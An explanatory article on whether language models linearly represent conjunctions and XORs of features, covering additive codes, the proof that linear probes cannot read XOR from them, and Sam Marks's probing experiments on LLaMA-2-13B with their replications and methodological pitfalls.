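# Linear representation of feature conjunctions and XORs in language models

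## What does it mean to say that a model represents a feature linearly?

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. Much of their work rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that properties of the text, called features, correspond to directions in the space of those numbers. If so, a weighted sum of the numbers is enough to tell whether a feature is present. Here a feature is something that an input either has or lacks, such as "the statement contains the word 'not'".

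Combinations of features complicate this account. In January 2024, Sam Marks gave LLaMA-2-13B short statements about cities, each beginning with "Alice:" or "Bob:" and some containing "not". Using a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers, he could predict almost without error whether a statement had exactly one of two features, beginning with "Alice:" and containing "not". This combination is called the exclusive-or (XOR) of the two features. It has no name in ordinary language, and it is hard to see how a model trained to predict text would use it. Moreover, if each feature simply added its own fixed vector to the model's numbers, no weighted sum could recover the XOR. How to interpret the result depends largely on what "represents" means.

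### Activations and probes

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model keeps a vector (a list of numbers) that each layer updates. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, this vector is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Its values at a given layer and token position are called activations.

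Two kinds of layer add to the stream. Attention layers carry information from one token to another, so the vector at the full stop of a statement can hold information about an "Alice:" at its start. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each token separately. In its simplest form, an MLP layer takes many weighted sums of the activations, passes each through the function ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero, and adds a linear combination of the results back into the stream. Without ReLU or another nonlinear function, the MLP layer could only compute weighted sums. A single ReLU unit is enough to compute the conjunction of two features. If *a* and *b* are each 0 or 1, then ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1) equals 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise.

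A linear probe is the standard tool for finding out what the activations contain. It computes a score, *w*·*x* + *c*, where *x* is the vector of activations, *w* is a list of weights and *c* is a constant, and it predicts that the feature is present when the score is above zero. The experimenter fits *w* and *c* on labelled examples, then measures accuracy on examples held out from the fitting, because a probe with thousands of weights can fit a small training set by luck. If half the examples have the feature, guessing gives 50% accuracy.

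Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that work of this sort flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers probed for features such as syntactic categories and sentence length. Restricting the probe to weighted sums matters because a more flexible classifier might compute the feature from other information in the activations, and its success would then be evidence more about the classifier than about the model.

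### The additive code

The simplest account of why probes succeed is an additive code: the activations are a sum of fixed vectors, one for each feature present, with no further term for combinations. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the idea the form in which most later work uses it. In symbols,

*x* = *z*₁*v*₁ + *z*₂*v*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*v*ₘ,

where *v*ᵢ is the vector for feature *i*, and *z*ᵢ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent.

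Take a toy model with only two numbers in its activations. Let "begins with Alice" add the vector (2, 1) and "contains not" add the vector (0, 1). The four possible inputs then look like this:

| Features present | Activations | Score with weights (0.5, 0) | Score with weights (−0.5, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| "Alice" only | (2, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| "not" only | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
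| both | (2, 2) | 1 | 1 |

The first set of weights detects "Alice" and the second detects "not", each unaffected by the other feature. Neither set of weights points along the vector of the feature it detects. If a probe for "not" used that feature's own vector, (0, 1), as its weights, the scores would be 0, 1, 1, 2, and "Alice" alone would score the same as "not" alone. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish probe weights from feature vectors for this reason. To detect one feature without interference, a probe's weights must be at right angles, or nearly so, to the vectors of all the other features, but the feature vectors need not be at right angles to one another.

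An additive code can describe all of the roughly million combinations of twenty features with twenty vectors. It also lets researchers read one feature without knowing the rest, and edit a feature by adding or subtracting its vector. For example, subtracting (0, 1) from (2, 2) leaves (2, 1), exactly the activations of an "Alice" statement without "not", and adding the vector back restores the original. In the best-known demonstration on a real model, Anthropic researchers in 2024 found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet and strengthened it to steer the model's output towards the bridge.

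Networks might also be expected to learn additive codes because each layer begins by taking weighted sums. As Elhage and colleagues point out, this lets a unit in the next layer respond to an additively coded feature in a single step. Other codes would generally need more layers to decode.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis (all the features a network uses are directions) from a weak one (some are). The strong version has clear counterexamples. For instance, several models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that it doesn't cover the feature in question. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to be about one model, one place in it, one feature and one dataset.

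### AND, OR and XOR

Two features *a* and *b* can combine in several ways, and three of them matter here. With 1 for true and 0 for false:

| *a* | *b* | *a* AND *b* | *a* OR *b* | *a* XOR *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

XOR differs from OR only in the last row, where both features are present. Adding a feature to an input can never turn AND or OR from true to false, but adding *b* makes XOR false if *a* is present and true if it is absent.

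Some XORs are clearly useful for a model to compute. Whether "The city of Chicago is not in the United States" is true depends on whether the claim is true without the "not" and whether the "not" is present. The statement is true if and only if exactly one of these conditions holds, so a model that tracks truth needs their XOR. It has no similar reason to compute the XOR of "Alice" and "not".

The XOR of two features may not be linearly readable. Lee and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment on a small transformer trained on Othello games. Linear probes distinguished black stones from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy. When the same researchers relabelled the stones as "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99%. The two labellings differ by an XOR (up to negation) with "Black is to move", a feature that can be nearly determined from the move number alone.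 So in that network, linear probes could read one feature almost perfectly but were much less accurate on its XOR with another.

As Elhage and colleagues note, whether a code is additive also depends on what counts as a feature. If the toy model had a third number that was 1 whenever exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present, the code would be additive again, over three features instead of two. If any function of the input can be a feature, any code can be made additive this way. Elhage and colleagues avoid such a loose definition because "cat" and "car" seem like real units of description and arbitrary mixtures of them do not. They tentatively define features as properties that a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron to. It is not obvious whether a given XOR meets this definition.

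### Salience, superposition and sparsity

Features also differ in salience, meaning how much the activations vary along a feature's direction. In the toy model, "Alice" shifts the activations by about 2.2 units and "not" by 1, so "Alice" is more salient. High probe accuracy is weak evidence of salience, because a probe can perfectly read a feature that shifts the activations by a hundredth of a unit if everything else along the probe's direction varies by less.

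Models presumably represent far more features than their activations have dimensions. The proposed explanation, called superposition, is that a model stores features along nearly perpendicular directions, since a high-dimensional space has room for far more of these than it has dimensions. Because the directions are not exactly perpendicular, each feature that is present slightly disturbs the reading of the others, an effect called interference.

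That drawback is tolerable when features are sparse, meaning only a few are present in any one input. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were often present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

### Three claims in one word

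The claim that a model represents a feature linearly may mean that a linear probe can read the feature, that the feature has its own direction in the model, or that later computation uses it.

Marks explicitly adopts the weakest of these senses, in which a model linearly represents a feature if some linear probe classifies it accurately. He would normally reserve the phrase for cases where the model uses the direction. Even the weak sense excludes some information that the activations contain. In the two-number toy model, the activations determine both inputs to the XOR, and therefore the XOR itself, but no linear probe can classify it accurately. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in neuroscience in *Use and usability*. Signals leaving the retina contain information about an object's identity, but a linear decoder can extract it only after later processing.

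However, a probe can succeed by detecting something other than the intended feature. If every "Alice" statement in a dataset happened to concern a European city, a probe for "Alice" might be detecting Europe, and testing it on held-out examples from the same dataset would not reveal this. The gap between the two classes may also be tiny. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, therefore distinguish features that a probe can merely separate from features whose score stays within a small error of 1 when present and 0 when absent. The second kind is better suited to further computation. They prove that when two features are merely separable, an additional MLP layer may be unable to make even their AND separable.

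The claim that a feature has its own direction is stronger. In the toy model, the weights (0, 1) gave scores of 0, 1, 1 and 2. With a threshold of 0.5, these weights form a perfect probe for "Alice" OR "not", but the model has no vector for OR. The probe works because two vectors that are there for other reasons overlap. Evidence that an XOR has its own direction would have to be a vector that the model adds when, and only when, exactly one of the features is present. Probe accuracy doesn't show whether the difference the probe reads comes from such a vector.

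Whether the model uses the feature is a further question, and testing it requires changing the activations and seeing whether the output changes to match. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, did this with a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had instructed to answer deceptively. They broke the activations down with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. They then ranked the dictionary's entries by how closely each aligned with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each. The top hundred entries in the two rankings had only twelve in common.

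Removing sixteen entries that ranked high in both rankings flipped the model's answer on 13% of statements. Removing sixteen that ranked high only in the probe's ranking flipped 6%, and removing sixteen random entries flipped 1%. Much of what the probe relied on had little effect on the model's answers. The separation is far from total, though, because twelve shared entries is about twenty times as many as expected by chance, and removing the entries specific to the probe did have some effect.

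That experiment had an obvious output to measure, because a truth feature should affect whether the model answers "True" or "False". But it is hard to say what a model would do differently if it used the feature "begins with Alice" XOR "contains not".

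## Why can an additive code yield AND and OR but not XOR?

In the toy model with two numbers, a linear probe could read "Alice" OR "not", but none could read their XOR. A short proof shows that no linear probe can read XOR from any additive code, regardless of the number of dimensions or the choice of feature vectors.

Suppose the activations are *o* when an input has neither of two features. Feature *a* adds the vector *p*, feature *b* adds the vector *q*, and everything else about the input stays the same. The four possible activation vectors are then *o*, *o* + *p*, *o* + *q* and *o* + *p* + *q*, which are the corners of a parallelogram. Because *a* adds the same vector whether or not *b* is present, it also changes a linear probe's score by the same amount. If *f*(*a*, *b*) is the score, then *f*(1,1) − *f*(0,1) = *f*(1,0) − *f*(0,0), or

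*f*(1,1) + *f*(0,0) = *f*(1,0) + *f*(0,1).

In an additive code, a linear probe's scores for (1,1) and (0,0) have the same sum as its scores for (1,0) and (0,1). A probe for XOR must give positive scores to (1,0) and (0,1), and scores of zero or less to (1,1) and (0,0). The first sum would then be at most zero and the second would be positive, so no linear probe can compute XOR from an additive code.

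A linear probe can read AND or OR as long as *p* and *q* do not lie along the same line. Some probe then has the score *a* + *b*, which is 0 when neither feature is present, 1 when exactly one is, and 2 when both are. A cut-off at 0.5 gives OR, and a cut-off at 1.5 gives AND. XOR means "OR but not AND", so it is true only between the two cut-offs, where *a* + *b* = 1. Picking out that range takes both cut-offs, and a linear probe has just one.

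### The 75% baseline

An OR probe gives the right answer for XOR unless both features are present, so it scores 75% if the four cases are equally common. No linear probe of an additive code can do better, because the equation above forces at least one wrong answer in every set of four. An XOR probe with 75% accuracy is therefore no evidence that the model combines the features, even though guessing would give only 50%.

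A commenter on Marks's *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024) applied this baseline to Pythia-70m, a model with 70 million parameters. Probes beat 75% only at the last layer, at training step 16,000.

The baseline is higher if the four cases are not equally common. A linear probe for XOR on an additive code must get at least one case wrong, so its best accuracy is 100% minus the share of the rarest case. If each feature occurs independently in 10% of inputs, both occur together in 1%, and an OR probe is 99% accurate on XOR because it is wrong only when both occur.

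A third feature that coincides with the XOR, such as "concerns a European city", can also raise accuracy even when the code is additive. So accuracy above 75% shows a departure from additivity only if the four cases are equally common and otherwise alike.

### The interaction term

It helps to have a formula for that departure. Let *h* be the average activations for each of the four cases, and write *a* and *b* as +1 for present and −1 for absent. Then any code, additive or not, fits the form

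*h* = *c* + *a* *u* + *b* *v* + *ab* *w*.

Here *c*, *u*, *v* and *w* are vectors, and *w* is the interaction term. (It is not the list of probe weights, which is *r* from here on.) The formula always fits because it has four unknown vectors for four averages. Solving for the last one gives

*w* = ¼ [*h*(both) − *h*(*a* only) − *h*(*b* only) + *h*(neither)].

In an additive code, the bracket is zero. Otherwise, *w* measures how far the four averages are from forming a parallelogram. *w* also encodes the XOR, because the product *ab* is −1 when exactly one feature is present and +1 when both or neither are.

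For the four averages, a probe with weights *r* can separate the XOR cases from the others if and only if *r*·*w* is larger in absolute value than both *r*·*u* and *r*·*v*, meaning that the interaction affects the score more than either feature does separately. If *w* points out of the plane that contains *u* and *v*, the probe can use weights at right angles to both *u* and *v*, which leaves only the interaction, however short *w* is.

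For example, the toy model could have a third number that is 0.1 when "Alice" and "not" are both present and 0 otherwise. The four activation vectors would then be (0, 0, 0), (2, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 0.1), and *w* would be (0, 0, 0.025). The weights (0, 1, −20) give scores of 0, 1, 1 and 0, which is the XOR. However, the weight of −20 also multiplies any noise in the third number by twenty, so with a cut-off at 0.5, a fluctuation of just over 0.025 is enough to flip the answer.

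In this example, the probe reads an XOR even though the third number stores an AND. Storing the OR or the XOR instead would also produce an interaction term, differing only in size and sign. An accurate XOR probe is therefore evidence that *w* is not zero, but not that the model computed an XOR.

The same decomposition works for properties with more than two values. In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied it to words that belong to more than one grammatical class, such as "walk", which can be a noun or a verb. They split the average activations for "walk" as a verb into four parts: an overall average, an effect of the word, an effect of the class, and an interaction specific to "walk" as a verb. Sampling noise would make even an additive code seem to have a small interaction, so they estimated each part separately on two halves of the data and measured how closely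 the estimates agreed.

An interaction appeared in all six pretrained transformers examined, and it grew across the layers. It partly shared directions with the word and class effects.

Houghton and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial languages in which they controlled the interaction. When the language had no interaction, networks with a purely linear hidden layer never developed one, at any width. This is consistent with the proof, since weighted sums of additive inputs are still additive. Networks with ReLU units did develop a small but detectable interaction in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% expected from false positives.

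### Fourteen functions or sixteen

XOR is one of sixteen possible functions of two binary features, since the output can be true or false in each of the four cases. According to *Boolean Functions*, a university course page, a linear classifier that takes the two features as inputs can compute fourteen of the sixteen, all except XOR and its negation.

Any other arrangement of four points in a plane also leaves at least one function and its negation unreadable. If the points are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, its diagonals cross, and no straight line can separate the ends of one diagonal from the ends of the other. Otherwise, at least one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three or on its edge, and no line can separate that point from them.

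A code in two dimensions can make XOR linearly readable only if some other function of the two features is not. Suppose the activations are (0, 0) for neither feature, (1, 0) for *a* only, (0, 1) for *b* only and (0.25, 0.25) for both. The coordinates sum to 0, 1, 1 and 0.5, so a linear probe can read XOR with a threshold of 0.75. But the point for both features lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, so no linear probe can read AND.

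A third dimension removes this trade-off if the four points do not all lie in one plane. A probe in three dimensions has three weights and a constant, which is enough to give four such points any four scores, so all sixteen functions of the two features are readable. The points of an additive code always lie in one plane, however many dimensions there are, because they form a parallelogram. But in a model with thousands of dimensions, moving one point even slightly out of that plane makes all sixteen functions readable.

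### A rough AND and an accurate one

Additive codes are often said to provide AND for free. This is true of a probe that only has to land on the correct side of a cut-off. It is not true if later computation needs a number close to 1 when both features are present and close to 0 otherwise. With *a* and *b* written as 0 and 1 again, these are the best approximations that a weighted sum and a constant can give:

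| *a* | *b* | *a* AND *b* | Best fit: *a*/2 + *b*/2 − 1/4 | *a* XOR *b* | Best fit: 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/2 |

In every case, the fit for AND is wrong by 1/4 and the fit for XOR, which does not depend on the features, is wrong by 1/2.

As the proof showed, *f*(1,1) − *f*(1,0) − *f*(0,1) + *f*(0,0) is zero for any linear score. For a true AND it equals 1, so the sizes of the errors in the four cases must total at least 1, and at least one error must be 1/4 or more. For XOR it equals −2, so at least one error must be 1/2 or more. A cut-off at 1/2 works with errors of 1/4 but not with an error of 1/2, so a linear score can give a correct yes-or-no reading of AND but not of XOR.

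The two functions are also linked by an identity:

*a* XOR *b* = *a* + *b* − 2(*a* AND *b*).

The XOR of two features equals *a* + *b* − 2(*a* AND *b*). If both features are present, for instance, this is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. Replacing the exact AND with the linear approximation from the table gives *a* + *b* − 2(*a*/2 + *b*/2 − 1/4), which is 1/2 for all values of *a* and *b*, so the approximate AND that an additive code provides doesn't help to represent XOR.

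Adding an accurate AND to the code makes XOR linearly readable. If an MLP unit computes ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1) and adds the result to the residual stream along a new direction, a linear probe can subtract twice that result from *a* + *b* to get the XOR exactly, even if no part of the model computes or uses XOR. So a model that stores accurate ANDs for many pairs of features, as in the constructions of Hänni and colleagues, also makes the XORs of those pairs readable.

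Researchers can also supply the missing AND themselves. For features that are 0 or 1, *a* AND *b* is the product *ab*, so a classifier that can multiply two probe scores can compute their XOR. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) applies this to monitoring chatbots for responses that refuse a harmless request or comply with a risky one, which is the XOR of "the prompt is risky" and "the response is a refusal". A linear classifier on the risk and refusal scores cannot express this XOR cleanly, but a quadratic one can. The quadratic classifier's success would not show that the chatbot's activations contain an interaction, because the classifier does the multiplication.

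### When even AND fails

So far, each case has been a single point, but the activations of real inputs vary for many other reasons. That variation can prevent a linear probe from reading even the yes-or-no AND perfectly. A commenter on Marks's post gave an example in which the activations are two independent numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. Feature *a* is present when *x*₁ is above 0.5, and feature *b* is present when *x*₂ is above 0.5. A linear probe can read either feature perfectly, but not their AND. The points (0.4, 1) and (1, 0.4) each lack one of the features, yet their midpoint, (0.7, 0.7), has both. A linear score at a midpoint is the average of the scores at the two ends, so if both ends fall below the cut-off, the midpoint must as well. The best cut-off of the form *x*₁ + *x*₂ = constant is at 4/3, and it misclassifies one input in twelve.

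The features in this example do add fixed vectors. Feature *a* adds 0.5 to the first number, but that number also includes a random remainder between 0 and 0.5, which varies as widely as the feature's contribution.

Marks agreed that his claim about AND failed here and proposed a condition to repair it. The activations for each of the four cases must cluster around that case's average, and the clusters must be tight compared with the distances between them. A probe can then read AND with high accuracy, though it will still misclassify a few points if the clusters are bell-shaped.

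Hänni and colleagues distinguish features that are separable from features that can be scored accurately. A feature is weakly linearly represented if some weights *r* give every input with the feature a higher score than every input without it. A set of features is ε-linearly represented if each has weights whose score, after adding a constant, is within ε of the feature's true value (0 or 1) on every input. Both features in the counterexample are weakly linearly represented, but neither is ε-linearly represented for any ε below 1/2, because inputs just above and just below 0.5 have almost identical scores.

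If two features are ε-linearly represented with ε below 1/4, a linear probe can always read their AND. The sum of their scores is above 2 − 2ε when both are present and below 1 + 2ε otherwise, and these ranges do not overlap. Garg and colleagues call nearly the same condition linear accessibility and show that an additive code does not guarantee it, because features can interfere with each other.

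The stricter definition matters most when one computation builds on another. An MLP layer with fixed weights can magnify the difference between two inputs only by a limited factor. In the counterexample, the points (0.501, 0.9) and (0.499, 0.9) differ on AND, and other such pairs are even closer together. So no single layer can give one point in every such pair a score near 1 and the other a score near 0.

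Hänni and colleagues make the stronger claim that a layer may be unable to make the AND even separable, but this does not follow from their example. The example uses the same square of points, stretched and centred on zero. There, the smaller of *x*₁ and *x*₂ is above the cut-off exactly when both features are present, and a layer of ReLU units can compute the smaller of two numbers, so a probe can separate the AND. Their argument rules out computing the AND with a small error, but not making it separable.

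Features with small errors can be combined without this difficulty. Let *s* and *t* be the scores for *a* and *b*, each within ε of the true value, with ε below 1/2. Then ReLU(*s* + *t* − 1) is within 2ε of *a* AND *b*. Subtracting twice this value from *s* + *t* gives a result within 2ε of *a* XOR *b*.

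## What did the experiments on language models find?

The discovery that probes can read XORs of unrelated features came from a dispute over a different paper. At the end of 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind criticised a method that searches for a model's knowledge without labelled examples. In one experiment they added a random word, "banana" or "shed", to each prompt, and the method learned to detect that word instead of the truth. Marks doubted that this was possible, because a linear probe could do it only by reading an XOR from the activations.

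Rohin Shah, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that language models encode the XOR linearly. If a model has one dimension each for *a*, *b* and *a* XOR *b*, later layers can compute any function of the two features as a weighted sum. Shah thought this was useful enough that models might do it by default. He had also seen the XOR in plots of the activations, though the paper did not include those plots.

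Shah did not extend the claim to every pair of features. He wrote that three dimensions might sometimes be too many to use for two features, and that the XOR might be especially useful in the prompts his team had studied. For example, when "Yes" or "No" follows a statement, the answer is right if exactly one of "the answer is No" and "the statement is true" holds. He guessed that the pattern would recur elsewhere, but called this speculation.

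Marks had plotted many datasets of true and false statements without noticing anything of the kind. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, published on 3 January 2024, he called Shah's claim "absolutely bonkers" and described the experiments he had run to refute it, which instead convinced him that Shah was right.

### The claim

Marks named the claim "representation of arbitrary XORs", or RAX. Its strongest form is that whenever a language model linearly represents two features, it also linearly represents their XOR. For example, if a model represents by layer 5 whether a text is positive and whether it is about soccer, then under RAX a probe on a slightly later layer could pick out the texts that have exactly one of these properties.

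Marks states the claim more briefly as models "compute and linearly represent" such XORs. A probe can test only whether the XORs are linearly represented, since it can read an XOR even if no part of the model computes it.

A single pair of linearly readable features whose XOR is not linearly readable would refute the strongest form of RAX. The Othello network may provide one. Probes there distinguished "mine" from "yours" well but did poorly on black versus white, which is the XOR of "mine" versus "yours" and whose turn it is. If the turn was also linearly readable, which seems likely, RAX fails in that network. However, the network was a small transformer trained on game moves, and RAX is about language models.

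### Alice, Bob and the cities

For his main experiment, Marks reused two sets of statements from *The Geometry of Truth*, his earlier work with Max Tegmark. One set has about 1,500 statements placing a city in a country, some true and some false. The other has their negations. Marks put "Alice:" in front of half the statements and in front of the negations of those same statements, and "Bob:" in front of the rest. He then tracked three features: has_alice, has_not and label, which is 1 if the statement is true. These examples show all eight combinations:

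| Statement | has_alice | has_not | label | has_alice XOR has_not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice: The city of Lyon is in France. | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Alice: The city of Lyon is not in France. | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Alice: The city of Osaka is in Chile. | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Alice: The city of Osaka is not in Chile. | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bob: The city of Quito is in Ecuador. | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bob: The city of Quito is not in Ecuador. | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
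| Bob: The city of Leeds is in Kenya. | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob: The city of Leeds is not in Kenya. | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The model was LLaMA-2-13B, which Meta released in July 2023. For each statement, Marks took the 5,120 numbers in the layer 14 residual stream at the final full stop. Any information there about the name or the "not" must have come from earlier in the sentence.

Marks used logistic regression to fit a separate probe for each feature and each XOR. This standard method chooses the weights that make the training labels most probable. He trained on 80% of each set (about 2,400 statements) and tested on the remaining 20% (about 600).

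The XOR probes classified the test statements perfectly or almost perfectly. The four combinations of has_alice and has_not are equally common, so if the activations encoded the two features additively, the probe for their XOR could have reached at most 75% accuracy. Luck cannot explain the difference, because a probe with a true accuracy of 75% would usually score within about two percentage points of that on 600 test statements. LLaMA-2-13B's activations therefore contain an interaction term for "Alice" and "not".

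Some of the XORs are less surprising than others. For example, the XOR of has_not and label is 1 exactly when the claim would be true without the "not", which a model that tracks truth might compute anyway. Marks chose has_alice XOR has_not as his main example because it has no such natural meaning.

Shah suggested that this XOR might be useful, because a model might need to combine other features with "not" to handle negation. He thought the model might compute these combinations indiscriminately and then use only some of them. Marks agreed that this was a sensible hypothesis.

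### How prominent the XOR is

Marks also used principal component analysis (PCA) to see how much the activations varied with each feature. PCA finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most, and so on. The feature has_not appeared along the first of these directions and has_alice along the third. Their XOR began to appear only from about the sixth.

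When Marks plotted components 7 to 10 and coloured the points by the XOR, the two colours still partly overlapped. A commenter pointed out that separating them might take further components, which capture even less variation. So although the XOR was easy to read, it was much less salient than either feature.

The order of the components depends on the dataset, though. Half of these statements contain "not", and little else varies except the name, the city and the country. In ordinary text, thousands of other properties vary, so has_not would probably not be the first component.

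### Other names and other words

In one variant of the set-up, Marks put "Alice" or "Bob" at the end of the statement and read the activations at the name. At that position, has_alice depends only on the token the model is processing, and only information about "not" has to come from earlier in the sentence. Marks also subtracted each of the two sets' average activations from the activations in that set. Probes could then no longer read has_not, but they could still read its XOR with has_alice.

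Another variant used passages of random text generated by LLaMA-13B instead of the cities. After each passage came either "true" or "false", then either "shed" or "banana". Marks tracked whether "true" occurred (has_true) and whether "banana" did (has_banana). His probes classified the XORs perfectly or almost perfectly in all the cases he examined.

The banana variant best answers Shah's point about "not" because it contains no systematic negation. Marks considered has_true XOR has_banana a clearer example of a useless XOR than his original one. Models may still treat "true" and "false" specially because these words often comment on the text before them, but it is hard to see why that treatment should depend on whether the next word is "banana".

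### Two replications that mostly failed

A researcher at OpenAI tried a similar experiment on one of the company's internal models, using a random sample of 100,000 Amazon reviews. The features were whether the text began with "Alice" and whether the review was positive. Probes for each feature were more than 90% accurate, but the accuracy of the probe for their XOR varied by layer and reached at most 75%. The researcher expressed low confidence in the result and noted that the set-up was not exactly comparable.

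The 75% limit assumes an additive code in which both features can be read perfectly. If a probe could read sentiment with only 90% accuracy, the limit would be lower, because an OR probe would be right on half the "Alice" reviews and 90% of the others, or 70% overall. The result is therefore consistent with a weak interaction. But if the model had encoded the XOR as clearly as sentiment, the XOR probe should have reached 90% too.

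Clément Dumas did the other replication, on Pythia-70m. The XOR probes exceeded 75% accuracy only at step 16,000, about a ninth of the way through the 143,000 steps of training. Taken literally, this means that the XOR became slightly readable and then stopped being readable, which doesn't look like a model steadily building up a useful feature. A modified copy of Marks's code, *geometry-of-truth*, adds support for intermediate versions of a model, so researchers can follow RAX through the training of the Pythia models.

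Model size might explain the failure on Pythia-70m, since LLaMA-2-13B has about 200 times as many parameters. For the OpenAI result, the texts are a more likely cause than model size. Marks's city statements are short and nearly identical in form, with only a few words between the name and the full stop. In a review, "Alice" can be a hundred words or more from the end, and the sentiment may be spread over all of them. One commenter suspected that the XOR was readable only because Marks's texts were so short, simple and uniform.

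Ryan Greenblatt predicted a limited form of RAX, in which models combine very salient features, such as the presence of a particular word, with many other features, and combine less salient ones with few. He guessed that all the features in Marks's experiments were among the fifty or so most salient for those inputs. Marks doubted that the truth of a statement ranked that high, because he thought basic facts, such as that the text is in English or that the sentence has ended, were probably more salient.

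The prediction does not easily explain the results on reviews. Sentiment is presumably one of the most salient features of a product review, and "Alice" is a particular word, so if salience is what matters, their XOR should have been one of the easier ones to read.

All these tests date from around January 2024, and later work has mostly studied related questions. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies whether models have a consistent direction for truth and whether it carries over to logically transformed statements. Those involve combinations that are useful for a model to track. The interaction that Houghton and colleagues found in 2026 is more relevant, but it was between a word and its grammatical class, which are closely related. It supports the view that additive codes are only approximate in language models, but it doesn't show that the XOR of any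 two features is readable.

### More weights than statements

Marks's probes each had 5,121 parameters (5,120 weights and a constant) but were trained on only about 2,400 statements. Giving every training statement a chosen score means solving about 2,400 linear equations in 5,121 unknowns, which is always possible if the activation vectors are linearly independent. A probe could therefore classify the training statements perfectly even if their labels were random.

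In 1965, Thomas Cover worked out how many labellings of a set of points a linear classifier can separate. If the points are in general position (without special alignments), a probe with 5,121 adjustable numbers can separate up to 5,121 of them under any labelling. With twice as many points, it can still separate them under half of all possible labellings. Accuracy on the training statements is therefore no evidence for RAX. The evidence has to come from accuracy on other statements, where a probe trained on coin-toss labels would score about 50%.

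Marks reported accuracy on held-out statements, but some probes scored well below 50% in his control experiment, which used a copy of the model with shuffled weights. A probe that has learned nothing should score close to 50%, so Greenblatt asked whether the training and test sets were independent. In a reply collected in *All of Sam Marks's Comments + Replies*, Marks agreed that they were not.

The problem comes from splitting a small, balanced dataset, because any accidental pattern in the training set is reversed in the test set. Suppose the dataset has ten statements about India, five true and five false. If the training set contains all five true ones and three of the false ones, a probe may learn that statements about India tend to be true. The two statements left for testing are both false, so the probe gets them wrong.

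For has_alice XOR has_not, this problem would make a probe less accurate. A statement and its negation share the name, the city and the country, but only one contains "not", so they always have opposite XOR labels. A probe that memorised the label of "Alice: The city of Lyon is in France" and applied it to other statements about Lyon would get the negation wrong. If Marks split the two sets independently, about 80% of the test statements had their opposites in the training set. Memorising cities would then have lowered the XOR probe's accuracy, so it can't explain a nearly perfect score.

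The pairing also means that the probe could not have succeeded by detecting something about the city or country, such as being in Europe, because any such property is the same for a statement and its negation. However, a statement and its negation also have the same has_alice label, so memorising cities could inflate the has_alice probe's accuracy. That matters less, since no one doubts that the model can carry the name forward to the end of a short sentence.

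One simple remedy is to keep each statement and its negation on the same side of the train/test split. A commenter instead proposed drawing about 500 training and 100 test statements at random from each set, with replacement. The draws would be independent, but some statements could appear in both training and testing.

Marks instead reran the experiment on a new dataset of 10,000 texts. Each had random text from LLaMA-13B, followed by either the model's top prediction for the next token or its hundredth, then "true" or "false", then "banana" or "shed". He used the rerun mainly to check that the scores far below 50% would disappear with more data. By Cover's formula, even a probe trained on all 10,000 texts could fit about 99% of their possible labellings, so held-out accuracy was still necessary.

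The rerun was not an ideal test of RAX, because RAX applies only to features that a probe can read, and the has_true probe did poorly. Marks was surprised by how poorly it did, and attributed this to reading the activations at the last token, one position after "true" or "false". He wrote that a more rigorous test would use features that don't depend on a single token and that linear probes can clearly read.

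### Control tasks

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang argued that a probe may do well on held-out data because it is good at learning the task, and not because the activations already encode the answer in a meaningful way. They proposed comparing each probe with one trained on a control task. To check a part-of-speech probe, for example, an experimenter gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "dog" might always count as a verb and "run" as an adjective. The experimenter then trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels and tests it on new sentences.

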